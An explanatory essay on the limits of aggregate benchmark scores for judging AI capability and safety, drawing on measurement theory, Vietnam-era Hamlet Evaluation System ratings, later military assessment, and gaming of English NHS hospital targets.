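# The limits of aggregate benchmark scores for judging AI safety and capability

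## What an aggregate benchmark score is and what it is used to decide

An aggregate benchmark score is a single number or grade that summarises an AI system's results on many test items. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the system's answers or actions, and an index is an aggregate score built from several benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which European Commission researchers review about 100 critical studies, traces the word "benchmark" to land surveyors, who measured heights from a groove in a fixed surface. Developers, customers, researchers and public authorities use aggregate scores to rank AI models, track progress in the field and help decide whether a system is safe to release. The usual alternative is qualitative judgement, in which people examine cases in context and give reasons without reducing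 them to a formula. Red teaming, where testers try to provoke a system into bad behaviour, is a common form.

### From one answer to an index

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how they collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. One question asks for the number of paired tendons supported by a small paired bone near the tail of hummingbirds. The model gives one answer to each question, and a second language model marks it right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, whatever the reasoning behind it. The benchmark score is the share of right answers: 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25.3% for its later GPT-5, and 55.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable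 5 in one edition of Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which leaves out the questions with images.

Those percentages depend heavily on how the organisers picked the questions. They tried each submission on several leading models and rejected the questions that the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and expert reviewers then cut these to about 6,000 candidates and finally to the published set. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues acknowledge that this selection partly explains the low early scores. To allow automatic grading, the organisers also required short, checkable answers and barred open-ended questions and matters of interpretation.

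An index combines several benchmarks, so its makers must also choose which to include and how much each counts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). HLE-Diamond, a refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions, counts for 10% of the index, so each question is worth a hundredth of a point on a scale of 0 to 100. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also counts for 10%, but it has only 66 tasks, which a model carries out through a computer's command line. Each task is therefore worth about fifteen times as much as an HLE-Diamond question.

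Some components don't start out as percentages. In AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects, graders check the work against a list of criteria and compare submissions in pairs, and the results go into an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Since the benchmark makes up 15% of the index, a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points. The data don't determine the divisor, so someone has to choose it, and a divisor of 1,000 would have doubled the effect on the index.

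The other way to build an index is to fit a statistical model to the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats each benchmark as an exam of unknown difficulty and estimates the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the AI models together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the approach from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

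1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, that is, how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D the model should score 50%. Epoch fixes the scale by placing two models on it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of equal difficulty and shallower slope.

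The fitted model can compare AI models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. This is useful because benchmarks can saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a scale that combines 41 benchmarks, which allows comparisons over periods longer than any one of them stays useful. However, an index value has no direct meaning on its own. Epoch AI calls it "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

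### Proxy, construct, reliability and validity

A thermometer that always reads two degrees high can illustrate four terms from measurement theory. The construct is the quality the instrument should measure, in this case body temperature. The reading is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the construct. Reliability is how far repeated or independent measurements agree, and this thermometer has excellent reliability because three readings in a row give 39.0. Validity is how far the evidence supports what people take a reading to mean and how they use it.

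Validity therefore depends on how a measurement is used. A parent who wants to know whether a fever has fallen since the morning can trust the faulty thermometer, because both readings have the same error. But a parent who gives medicine whenever it reads above 38.5 degrees will give it to a healthy child. A normal reading on any thermometer, however accurate, should do little to reassure a parent who fears appendicitis, since the illness can occur without a fever.

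HLE scores are fairly reliable with respect to which questions were drawn. GPT-5's score of 25.3% has a published margin of error of 1.7 points either way, about what chance would produce in a draw of 2,500 questions. Whether a score is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues write that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* criticizes benchmark developers for often working without formal notions of validity or reliability. When they do, users have to work out for themselves which claims a score supports.

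### The decisions that rest on scores

A customer choosing a model wants to know which of the available systems is better, and by how much hardly matters. An index ranks them, but only for the mixture of work that its weights describe. Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, had a total of 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model architectures, also lists its results by category, which were 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. A law office and a physics laboratory would draw very different conclusions from these results. Raschka warns against recomputing the total from them, because Artificial Analysis freezes some ratings and lets others move. Models with the same total can also differ in cost. Under an older version of the index, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra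 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but the average cost per task was $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1.

A claim of progress, such as that models improved faster this year than last, requires scores on a scale whose units stay the same size, not just a ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists tracking AI progress as one purpose of its index, but the company also replaces the tests as models master them. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google...* reported that the best score was 50 under version 4.0 and 73 under the previous version, though no model had become worse. Changing the problems within a single benchmark can also lower scores. The current index uses 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and omits 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. A model that solves those 30 and half of the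 others scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the subset. If all the models being compared solve the 30 omitted problems, their ranking is the same on both sets.

Even on an unchanged test, equal differences in score do not necessarily mean equal differences in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics, who is not 50% better at it than a pupil who scores 4. Differences are especially hard to interpret near the bottom of the scale. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues caution that small changes near zero on HLE are weak evidence of progress, because models sometimes get the right answer by luck.

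Forecasting relies on the same assumption about the scale, and also on the trend continuing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, uses fitted capabilities to project future models, estimate how fast algorithms improve and detect sudden accelerations. According to the forum post, however, modelling assumptions determine the intervals on the fitted scale, much as they do for IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not represent the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130, and an apparent acceleration in 2024 may be a measurement artefact. This objection doesn't rule out a real acceleration, but it does mean that a bend in the curve should be checked against evidence from outside the benchmarks.

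Benchmarks are central to the release and marketing of new models, as Eriksson and colleagues observe. A ranking is enough for marketing, but deciding whether a model is safe to release requires assurance that certain things will not happen, or will happen so rarely that the developer can accept the risk. An average is poorly suited to giving that assurance. AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5% of the Artificial Analysis index, has 657 simulated office tasks, and a model that breaks a guardrail in a task scores zero on that task. Even under this strict rule, one breach in the whole set lowers the index by at most 0.008 points, whatever the guardrail protected. Developers also run tests made specifically for safety, but a single failure has little effect on those scores too if they are averaged over many items.

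Regulators need benchmarks both to classify AI models and to check whether systems meet requirements. Eriksson and colleagues identify both uses in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 51 and Annex XIII, benchmarks help classify general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. This classification depends on a threshold, which is useful only if a given score means much the same from one year to the next. Under Article 15, benchmarks help assess whether high-risk systems meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

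Military buyers face a version of the same problem, with an adversary who tries to deceive the system. In *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS, an American think tank, argue that static question sets are a poor guide to performance amid the confusion of operations. They want armed forces to test how well a model interprets a commander's intent, as they test a junior staff officer. They think current benchmarks measure the wrong things, and a large part of their remedy is better measurement, including many more benchmarks built around military work and trials that compare the same task with and without AI.

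### The McNamara fallacy and the laws of Goodhart and Campbell

In a 1971 speech to marketing executives, the American opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described the habit of deciding by numbers alone. He called it the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company who was Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. The fallacy has four steps. First, people measure whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich thought acceptable as far as it went. Second, they disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary value. Third, they presume that what is hard to measure "really isn't very important", which he called blindness. Fourth, they say that it does not exist, which he called suicide.

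Sources disagree about what Yankelovich had in mind. Most accounts tie the phrase to the Vietnam War and official counts of enemy dead. A reader commenting on the newsletter sketchplanations says it came from Yankelovich's work with Ford when McNamara was there, and cites a November 1971 article by Yankelovich. The speech credits McNamara's methods with successes in both business and government, so it does not settle which account is right.

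Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) admits only questions with short, checkable answers. Such a rule is the first step by which a benchmark can go wrong, but it is harmless as long as people remember what it leaves out. Humanity's Last Exam states explicitly that it does not test open-ended research or creative problem-solving. The later steps occur if other people treat the score as a measure of intelligence or safety in general.

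The McNamara fallacy can arise from neglect alone, without anyone cheating or even trying for a high score. Two other observations describe what happens under pressure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

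AI developers have ample reason to chase high scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to obtain a high result on ARC-AGI. Test makers take precautions against leaked answers. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the Center for AI Safety and colleagues keep a private set of questions and list separately the models released after the test became public, since their developers could have seen the questions. These precautions do less about the subtler problem that a laboratory may direct its work towards whatever the popular tests reward.

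There are still good reasons to use aggregate scores. Benchmarks are cheap enough to run repeatedly while a model is in development, every model can be tested on the same items, and outsiders can often repeat the test. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but says that no existing metric is more useful for comparing language models. Every score also depends on human judgement. Experts approved the hummingbird question, for example, and somebody decided that the exam it came from should make up a tenth of an index. The evidence has to show when a combined score misleads the people using it to make a decision, and whether qualitative judgement would have done any better.

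## Case histories from war: measuring progress in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan

The McNamara fallacy is known mainly from the Vietnam War. During the war, the United States also developed a scoring system much like a modern AI index, with items, grades, averages and a headline number, and the US Army commissioned a test of it before the war ended. Operations assessment is the military term for judging whether a campaign is making progress towards its aims. In a conventional war, commanders can usually point to ground taken or targets destroyed, but in Vietnam the United States was fighting guerrillas and had no front line to move. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of operations assessment, describes how Robert McNamara and his staff tried to measure progress instead with the data-centred methods he had used at Ford. They built their system almost from scratch, over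 the objections of senior officers who felt that it dismissed their experience.

### Body counts and the crossover point

In 1966 the United States adopted a strategy of attrition: killing the communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong, faster than the enemy could replace them. Planners hoped to detect a "crossover point" at which losses overtook replacements. Units across the country reported their counts of enemy dead, and analysts at the American headquarters in Vietnam used computers to process the reports. The resulting body count was the main measure of progress from 1966 to 1968.

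Many of the counts were wrong. Units often could not confirm how many of the enemy they had killed, and some units counted civilians. Others inflated their figures to please superiors who wanted to see progress towards the crossover point. Even moderate inflation could make a growing enemy army appear to be shrinking. For example, if the enemy lost 6,000 fighters a month and recruited 8,000, its army would grow by 2,000 a month. But if units overreported deaths by 40%, headquarters would see 8,400 losses and conclude that the crossover point had passed.

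Mushen and Schroden argue that the body count in Vietnam would have been unsuitable even if it had been accurate, because it came from a failed strategic model. That model, attrition, treated the war as a contest to wear down the other side's supply of soldiers. But guerrillas can often choose when to fight, so they can reduce their losses by avoiding battle for a few months. A government can also lose the loyalty of a village while killing every guerrilla near it. With an accurate count, commanders could have judged how well they were carrying out the plan, but not whether the plan could win the war. Similarly, a benchmark can be scored without error and still be unsuitable if the skill it tests has little to do with the decision at hand.

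### How the Hamlet Evaluation System worked

The Hamlet Evaluation System was a more careful attempt. It began in January 1967 at McNamara's request, to measure pacification, the official word for bringing the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. Its unit of measurement was the hamlet, a subdivision of a village, and it covered between 11,000 and 13,000 hamlets each month.

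The American adviser in each district filled in a worksheet for every hamlet there. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) describes a worksheet with eighteen indicators, ranging from enemy military incidents and the hamlet's defence plan to schools, welfare and public works. For each indicator, the adviser read five short descriptions and chose the closest match, from E (worst) to A (best). A separate list covered problems such as refugees, corrupt officials and misconduct by friendly troops. Hamlets that the enemy controlled received the label VC instead of grades.

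Officers at province level reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where staff entered them into a computer. Analysts reduced the reports to numerical scores and combined these into an "overall pacification number", which went to the highest levels of the Pentagon.

The quality of that number depended on how advisers filled in the form, which varied a good deal. One adviser took 45 minutes a month to complete his ratings and another took 40 hours. Of the 40 advisers whom Pool and colleagues interviewed, 28 had difficulty translating what they saw into the indicators' terms. Some rated health care only by the visits of mobile medical teams, because the worksheet mentioned nothing else. They thought they had to give an E to hamlets with a good government clinic five kilometres away, although the longer instructions allowed a higher grade.

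To average the grades, Pool and colleagues converted the letters to numbers, from 5 for an A down to 1 for an E. A hamlet where the guerrillas have gone and the militia is alert might get an A on all nine indicators of security. If its officials do nothing and its school has closed, it might also get an E on all nine indicators of government and development. Its average is then (9 × 5 + 9 × 1) / 18 = 3.0, or a C. A hamlet with eighteen Cs also averages 3.0, and so does one with an excellent school and attacks every night. The secure hamlet needs competent administrators and the one under attack needs soldiers, but nobody could tell that from the average.

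An average can hide change in the same way. If security in the first hamlet fell from A to C over a year while its government improved from E to C, its score would be 3.0 at both the start and the end of the year. In a national figure, gains in a quiet coastal province can also offset losses around the capital.

### The unequal steps between letter grades

Averaging also assumes that the steps between grades are equal. The scale for education shows how doubtful that was:

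| Grade | Schooling in the hamlet |
|---|---|
| A | At least 90% of children attend primary school; adults have a literacy programme, and there is access to secondary or vocational education |
| B | All children can reach a full primary school and at least 90% have enrolled, though attendance may be irregular |
| C | There are permanent classrooms, but at least 25% of children have not enrolled |
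| D | There are some part-time classes, without permanent classrooms in regular use |
| E | There is no government schooling, though an elder or priest may teach a little |

Moving a hamlet from D to C usually takes a building and a full-time teacher, while moving it from C to B may only take a campaign to enrol more children. Each move counts as one point when the grades are converted to numbers. A hamlet where 80% of the children have enrolled has too many enrolled for a C and too few for a B. Advisers complained of significant gaps between adjacent grades, and remarked that it would be hard to give even many parts of the United States an A for development.

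The letters only establish an order. Any set of numbers that decreases from A to E preserves that order, but the choice of numbers can determine which hamlet scores higher. The next table compares the hamlet with nine As and nine Es to the one with eighteen Cs.

| Numbers given to A, B, C, D and E | Nine As and nine Es | Eighteen Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5, 4.5, 4, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
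| 8, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The second series would make sense if moving from D to C were the hardest step, and the third if an A were a rare achievement. An analyst who uses 5 to 1 has chosen, perhaps without noticing, how much each step is worth. The makers of an AI index make a similar choice when they decide how many index points a gain in Elo rating is worth.

### The 1968 reliability study

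The army hired the Simulmatics Corporation for an outside check on the system. Ithiel de Sola Pool directed the team, which began fieldwork in August 1967. The researchers chose 40 districts, about 18% of those with American advisers, to cover a range of terrain and security levels. Special Forces officers and civilian analysts, working in pairs, questioned the advisers and promised them anonymity. In 28 of the districts, separate teams of students from Saigon University interviewed 543 residents and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The students were briefed only on the districts' general level of danger, and to the people they met, they did not appear to be part of the same study as the Americans.

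The analysts then read every interview and used the official criteria to give each hamlet three ratings, based on the residents' answers, the hamlet chief's answers, and their own judgement of all the answers together. They calculated the correlation between each of these ratings and the adviser's official rating. A correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation.

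| Compared with the official ratings | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | .07 | not calculated | not calculated |
| Hamlet chiefs | .35 | .53 | .30 |
| Analysts | .23 | .53 | .14 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of ratings have in common. That share is about 28% for security, 2% for the analysts' ratings of development, and 0.5% for the residents' overall ratings. Agreement was better on things people could count or could hardly miss. The analysts' ratings correlated with the official ones at .54 on enemy military incidents and .39 on education, where, as Pool and colleagues pointed out, anyone can count heads and classrooms. On misconduct by friendly troops, which was not included in the average, the official ratings had slightly negative correlations with those of residents, chiefs and analysts.

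Despite these results, the researchers called the system "basically sound" as a reporting device for the whole country and for areas as small as a district. They based this on the substantial number of hamlet averages that fell within one letter grade of the comparison ratings. This is a weak test, because more than 80% of the hamlets in the sample had an official grade of B or C, and two unrelated sets of ratings would often come that close. The researchers themselves calculated that chance alone would have put 66.8% of hamlets within one grade of the residents' rating, compared with the actual figure of 68.9%.

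They had a better argument about the correlations. The comparison ratings were also rough, so an adviser's rating could be closer to the truth than to any of them. The choice of hamlets may have lowered the correlations too. Hamlets in the two least controlled categories, E and VC, were too dangerous for the students to visit, and leaving out one end of a scale usually lowers the correlation between two sets of ratings. But this also left the system unchecked where the government was weakest, and advisers had difficulty visiting those places. Of the eleven advisers who considered security in their district low, seven visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets in a reporting period.

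The higher agreement with hamlet chiefs also calls for some caution. Nearly half of the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources, so in some districts the chief may have supplied both the official rating and the check on it. More fundamentally, Pool and colleagues stated that they were testing reliability, not validity. They had no independent measure of pacification to compare with the ratings, so they could not establish whether a hamlet rated B was more loyal or better governed than one rated C.

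The researchers found no evidence that advisers inflated their ratings the way units had inflated body counts, although the advisers' overall ratings were more optimistic than those from other sources. Only one adviser said that his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings, and two of the 40 had felt direct pressure from their Vietnamese counterparts but had not given in. The advisers may have been honest partly because officers higher up cared little about the scores, and few used them for anything but briefings. The researchers wanted headquarters to take the system more seriously, but warned that advisers might interpret greater emphasis as a call to show progress. They advised the army to keep the scores out of officers' performance reviews, a practical precaution against Goodhart's law, which Goodhart formulated several years later.

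### Bombing at the rounding threshold

The 1968 study also warned that the ratings were not yet reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet. The Air Force nevertheless later used hamlet scores to help decide which places to bomb. By then the scoring method had changed, and an algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions on security, politics and the economy into a rating from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure). In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2018) used a detail of that algorithm to measure what the scores led people to do.

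The algorithm calculated a continuous rating and then rounded it to a whole number, so a hamlet at 3.49 became a 3 and one at 3.51 became a 4. Because computing capacity was short, nobody saved or printed the unrounded ratings, and the planners saw only whole numbers. Dell and Querubin found that the Air Force was substantially more likely to bomb hamlets whose ratings had just rounded down than those whose ratings had just rounded up.

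This comparison is close to an experiment. Two groups of hamlets with ratings a few hundredths of a point apart should have similar terrain, guerrillas and local government. The printed grade changes abruptly between them, so it is the likely cause of an abrupt difference in bombing. An ordinary comparison between hamlets graded 3 and hamlets graded 4 couldn't isolate the grade's effect, because those graded 3 would be less secure on average and might have been bombed more even without scores.

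The economists used the same threshold to estimate the effects of the bombing, and found that it increased the military and political activity of the communist insurgents, weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic life. If the increased activity then lowered a hamlet's next rating, the system would have made the hamlet more likely to be bombed again. A second comparison, between neighbouring military regions with different strategies, suggested that reliance on overwhelming firepower also increased insurgent attacks.

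The study is good evidence that planners acted on a rounded grade. It doesn't establish that the algorithm measured security badly, since bombing insecure hamlets would have done similar harm even if planners had used a perfectly accurate score. The study's estimates apply most directly to hamlets near a threshold. Dell and Querubin add that their results cannot settle whether a strategy built on winning local support would have served American aims better than staying out of the war. The same rounding problem arises wherever an organisation acts on a pass mark, because two cases that differ by less than the measurement error can fall on opposite sides of it.

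### Effects-based assessment in Iraq and Afghanistan

After Vietnam the American armed forces largely gave up numerical measures of progress and relied on the judgement of commanders, which was seldom tested in long campaigns during the rest of the Cold War. In the 1990s faster computers and the example of business management revived interest in numbers, and a doctrine called effects-based operations became influential. Its advocates wanted to choose targets according to how an attack would affect the enemy's behaviour, instead of counting destruction as a success in itself.

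Effects-based assessment used two kinds of measure. A measure of performance records whether forces have completed a task, such as training a police battalion, and a measure of effectiveness records whether they have come closer to the objective, such as a town where people can go safely to market. This distinction improved on the body count, which mixed up the two. But planners expected to derive their measures by analyzing the enemy as a system of connected parts, assuming they could predict the result of striking each one. If a prediction was wrong, they would again be measuring the wrong thing.

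Staff in Iraq, applying the doctrine to an insurgency, plotted indicators over time, and some headquarters combined them into a weighted average. Mushen and Schroden quote the military historian Frederick Kagan, who complained in 2006 that the media were counting American casualties and the military was counting Iraqi soldiers. Both figures were easy to collect, and neither showed who was winning. Analysts also combined the army's reports in one large database, but it contained duplicates, errors and gaps. Totals from the database gave leaders more confidence than the data justified.

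From about 2007, colour-coded "stoplight" charts became more common. They rated each indicator with a single colour, usually green, amber or red. Staff could choose the colour after a discussion, which made it easier to take account of things that nobody could count. But the commander who received the chart could not tell from it which facts had led to an amber rating or how close the decision had been.

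In *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), Ben Connable examined assessment in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan and found similar failings in all three. He argued that quantitative analysis is an unsound way to judge progress against an insurgency. In Vietnam, he wrote, supplying data for assessments had become a military objective in its own right. His criticism applies especially to centralised assessment, in which a distant headquarters combines reports from very different places. A fall in attacks, for example, can mean that insurgents have left a town or that they control it so firmly that they no longer need to fight. An officer who lives there may know which it is, but an analyst in the capital who adds up the attacks from every town cannot tell.

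In 2008 General James Mattis, who headed the command responsible for joint doctrine, ordered his staff to stop using effects-based operations. He argued that enemies adapt and that war has too many variables for anyone to predict an action's outcome accurately. His order left American forces in Afghanistan without an agreed method of assessment, and successive commanders chose their own.

The international force in Afghanistan set up an assessment group in early 2009 that relied heavily on weighted averages of quantitative indicators. The group's head admitted, "Our metrics suck." General Stanley McChrystal, who took command that year, relied more on the judgement of officers in the field and on written explanations. His successor in 2010, General David Petraeus, returned to mostly quantitative indicators and had staff rate progress towards each objective on a scale from red to green. General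 John Allen took over in 2011 and replaced that system with written answers to strategic questions and a set of qualitative standards. Because the method changed so often, there was no consistent set of ratings for comparing 2009 with 2012.

Commanders needed accurate assessments for their own planning, but they also had a stake in the results because they reported to policymakers who would decide how long the war went on. Mushen and Schroden write that some senior commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan selected metrics and shaped assessments to support the message of progress they wanted to deliver. Assessments for policymakers were often more optimistic than those for internal use, and sometimes contradicted them. This account rests partly on the authors' own experience, and Schroden is not a neutral judge of Petraeus's system because he helped design its replacement. Replacing numbers with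 prose would not have removed the temptation, because a commander can select encouraging anecdotes at least as easily as encouraging statistics.

### The case for the measurements

These wars share a weakness as evidence against aggregate scores. Strategy and measurement failed together, and no army fought the same war twice with a different method of assessment, so historians cannot separate their effects. Crude measures might have done little damage if the strategy had been sound, and a hopeless strategy might have failed even with excellent measures. The choice of cases is also a problem. Mushen and Schroden observe that leaders demand formal assessments mainly when progress is hard to see, and when violence in Iraq fell sharply, the demand fell too. Elaborate scoring systems therefore tend to appear in campaigns that are already in trouble, which would give them a poor record even if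 they did no harm.

Thomas Thayer, who headed the Southeast Asia Division of the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis, defended its methods after the war. Every two months his office had published reports that combined body counts and hamlet ratings with other quantitative and qualitative material to find patterns that could guide strategy. In *War Without Fronts* (1985), Thayer openly acknowledged the failings of the body count but mostly blamed poor data and poor analysis. He still believed systems analysis could be a workable way to assess a war against insurgents.

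The 1968 study gives him some support. Advisers who knew some Vietnamese agreed with the analysts to within one letter grade in 14 of 16 districts, compared with 6 of 12 for advisers who knew none. Ratings were also within one grade in all nine districts with a civilian adviser, compared with 11 of the other 19. The samples are small, and agreement is not the same as accuracy, but the results suggest that the army could have obtained better scores by choosing and training its raters better.

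A second defence is that scores with a constant bias can still show a trend, as a thermometer that always reads high can. Pool and colleagues used this argument, but their own figures give reason to doubt that the advisers' bias was constant. Half of the advisers changed some of their predecessor's ratings in their first month, and 18 of the 40 had been in their district for three months or less. After the army revised the system in May 1967, between 68% and 91% of advisers changed ratings in June, compared with between 17% and 55% in most regions in the following months. Some of that summer's rating changes probably came from new raters and new instructions rather than changes in the hamlets.

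The individual answers have proved useful to people who never relied on the summary score. To measure the effects of bombing, Dell and Querubin used answers to particular questions in the hamlet files, such as whether armed enemy forces had entered the hamlet that month, whether the village chief was regularly present day and night, and whether each post on the village committee was filled. They could do this decades later because archives had kept the answers. They also used a separate survey of public attitudes, so their conclusions did not depend entirely on the system they were studying.

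Some measures in Iraq were also useful at the time. In the western province of Anbar, Schroden worked with the regional command on measures based on a theory of how insurgents fight. A weaker force has few advantages, but it can choose when to attack, so the analysts compared the number of attacks their own side started with the number the enemy started. They also counted tips from civilians, who risked retaliation by informing and presumably did so more readily when they felt safe. Decision-makers at the command found these measures useful, though Mushen and Schroden note that the tips alone could not support a sweeping assessment. A working group at the command also met every week to debate how the main towns compared with written standards on matters such as security, government and essential services, and it reported its ratings directly to the commanding general.

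## Targets and ratings in hospitals, schools and country rankings

Researchers who study public services can sometimes check whether a better score reflects a real improvement. They can compare a government that adopts a target with a neighbour that does not, or compare the same pupils' results on two tests of the same subject. Such studies show that targets often improved what they measured, but official scores could exaggerate the improvement, and some of the damage occurred in areas the scores did not cover.

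### How England's hospitals earned their stars

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) treats patients for free and has long rationed care by making them wait. In the early 1990s some patients waited more than two years for hospital admission. From 2001 to 2005 the government published annual star ratings for NHS trusts in England, the local bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The Health Foundation's *Performance ratings for acute trusts* describes the scale as three stars for the highest performance, two for performing well overall, one for some cause for concern, and none for the poorest performance.

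Each rating used about 50 kinds of targets and indicators. The government put most emphasis on a few key targets, including waiting times, and added a "balanced scorecard" of wider indicators. A trust's stars also depended on how it compared with others, so it could lose a star without any change in its care. In July 2002 officials dropped two indicators after trusts complained about how they were constructed. According to a minister's answer in Hansard's *NHS Trust Star Ratings*, dropping them contributed to a lower rating for some trusts.

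In *How robust are hospital ranks based on composite performance measures?*, Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2005) built a composite index from hospital indicators and simulated how the ranking responded to random variation, different weights and different rules for combining the indicators. Subtle changes moved some hospitals almost half the length of the league table.

Managers of trusts with low star ratings could lose their jobs, and highly rated trusts gained more freedom from central control.

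### Ambulances at eight minutes

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood called this regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production targets. Their paper *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) begins with the regime's reported successes. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulance trusts had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40% before the ratings, but within a year of this becoming a key target, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

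The number of ambulances arriving in each successive minute after a call normally declines fairly smoothly. In some ambulance trusts it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which strongly suggested that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of trusts. Trusts also disagreed about which calls to count as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category, while others put in more than 50%.

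Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waiting times in emergency departments. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. To meet a limit on waits for a bed, staff put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds.

The worst documented harm occurred at a hospital whose eye department met its target for seeing new patients on time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

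Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the national improvement was false. Much of the data came from the organisations being assessed, and nobody audited it systematically. In the investigations they reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. Patient surveys provide a partial check. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they were, up from 69% two years earlier. The surveys support the claim that waits became shorter, but not the hospitals' 96% figure.

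The stars also did not reliably indicate the quality of treatment. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. They proposed regular audits of the data, some randomness in what inspectors check, and more face-to-face inspection. Goodhart's law also limits statistical monitoring. One method of monitoring deaths would have identified the family doctor Harold Shipman as early as 1988 if applied to old records, ten years before he stopped killing patients. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop when he felt under suspicion, and he would probably have stayed below the method's threshold if he had known it.

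### Waiting times in England and Scotland

Until 1999 the four countries of the United Kingdom had broadly the same health policy. Responsibility then passed to new governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and only England adopted strict targets with public ratings and sanctions. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the regime. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

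effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the countries and any trend they share. Waits for planned hospital treatment fell by 13 days on average relative to Scotland. At the 90th percentile, the wait that one patient in ten exceeds, they fell by 55 days. The study's regression coefficients also imply how much each country changed between 1997–99 and 2000–04:

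| Length of wait | England | Scotland | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4.5 days | +8.2 days | −12.7 days |
| 90th percentile | −21.0 days | +34.4 days | −55.4 days |

More than half of the estimated effect comes from longer waits in Scotland, so the estimate is right only if English waits would have grown in the same way without the targets. Some evidence supports this assumption. Waiting times in the two countries followed similar trends before 1999, and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland, which also lacked the regime, developed much as Scotland's did. The result also held after adjustment for health spending, staffing and need.

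The researchers looked for the damage that critics had predicted. English hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment relative to Scotland, with no significant change in emergency admissions or length of stay. Deaths within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a typical rate of about 16%. The researchers found no sign that hospitals had made urgent patients wait in order to treat those closest to the deadline.

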